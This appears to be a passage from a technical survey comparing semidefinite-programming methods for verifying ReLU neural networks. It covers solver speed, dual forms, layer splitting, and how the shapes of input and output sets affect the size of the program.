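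When Xue and colleagues passed DeepSDP to the solver in its dual form, it often ran more than ten times faster. The dual form was then more than three times as fast as Chordal-DeepSDP on the networks with 40-neuron layers. The doubly split version still scaled best with depth, but the dual form was faster on shallow networks.

They call the effect of the dual form surprising and suspect that it suits the solver's internal heuristics. The number of equations probably explains much of the effect. Solvers of this kind take a matrix variable and a list of linear equations, and a direct translation of the matrix inequality creates one equation per distinct entry, or 117,855 for a matrix of order 485. The dual form needs only one per multiplier, at most a few thousand. Our network would need 12,246 equations in the direct form and 412 in the dual form. The order of the matrix alone sets the number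 of equations in the direct form, so the choice between a box and a polytope would matter much less there.

*Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) presents a more general method, in which multipliers can be polynomials instead of constants. On networks with two neurons per layer, the version with the simplest multipliers was much faster than DeepSDP. With eight neurons per layer, DeepSDP did well on shallower networks but fell behind on deeper ones. Second-degree multipliers took longer than DeepSDP but gave nearly exact bounds on a network with eight layers of eight neurons.

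### Which input shapes the split programs accept

Chordal-DeepSDP accepts every input shape in this framework. Xue and colleagues allow any entry of the input block to be nonzero, so any P fits without changing the cliques. Newton and Papachristodoulou's 2022 method assumes a box input set and a polytope output set, with one program for each face of the polytope.

The paper writes the box as linear bounds, x − l ≥ 0 and u − x ≥ 0. With constant multipliers, these bounds add nothing to the input block, so the first layer's ReLU equations would become useless. But the paper states that the simplest multipliers match DeepSDP's accuracy, so the implementation probably also includes the products (x − l)(u − x).

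The timing tests give little information about the effect of input shape. Newton and Papachristodoulou run them on networks with a single input, where a box, a bounded polytope and an ellipsoid are all intervals. The cart model has four inputs, but its input set is a box.

Splitting by layers also doesn't help with wide layers or large inputs. For the image network, the first part would have order 784 + 64 + 1 = 849 however many layers follow. A box would allow a finer split, because its diagonal input block has no entries linking two inputs. The pixels could be divided into eight groups of 98, each with its own part of order 163. But sharing the first hidden layer among the eight parts would add about 15,000 unknowns, which would probably slow an interior-point solver. A method that handles the parts separately might benefit from the finer split. Neither research group tries this.

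The claim that splitting loses no accuracy also needs a qualification. Both groups compare their split programs with a DeepSDP that omits the constraints linking pairs of neurons in distant layers, since those constraints would fill in the zeros. Fazlyab and colleagues found these constraints very effective in deep networks, which benefit most from splitting. Xue and colleagues omit them on the grounds that these constraints aren't valid for sector-bounded functions in general, but they are valid when all neurons apply the same ReLU.

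### When the shape matters anyway

The input shape affects the program's size most when the polytope has many faces. In our network, the products of faces outnumber the neurons' 384 multipliers once the polytope has 29 or more faces. If the polytope is a box with a few extra limits, we can shrink the program by using the box encoding and adding only the products that involve the extra faces. One extra limit on total brightness would add 54 products to the 27 box multipliers, compared with 1,485 multipliers for all pairs of the 55 faces. The box products keep the inputs bounded, so this selection avoids the failure of the pair-selection heuristic, though it may give a looser bound than the full set.

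When a network has many inputs, the input set can account for most of the program's size, even without extra faces. In the image network, 784 of the 913 rows belong to pixels, and a box needs twice as many multipliers as the neurons do. Using an ellipsoid removes the box's multipliers but leaves the pixel rows. Removing both requires a description with fewer coordinates, such as an absorbed zonotope with few generators.

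The shape also affects the order indirectly, through the neuron ranges. Deleting a neuron that is always off removes a row and its multipliers, but a looser input set makes more neurons appear able to switch, so fewer can be deleted. If tight ranges allowed us to delete half of the neurons in our network, the order would fall from 156 to 92 and the work per step would fall by a factor of about ten. This reduction matters far more than the 26-multiplier difference between an ellipsoid and a box, so a shape that fits the true input set closely can require less work even if it needs more multipliers.

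For the output, the number of directions matters most. By the rough count above, an ellipsoid takes about as much computation as 1.1 half-space programs, while the 32 axis and diagonal directions for four outputs require 32 such programs. But the half-space programs are independent, so solving them at once on 32 processors with enough memory would take about as long as solving the ellipsoid program. Parallel solving may also help explain why the flight controller took only 0.08 seconds per direction while random networks of similar size took several seconds per program, although Khalife and colleagues don't comment on the difference.
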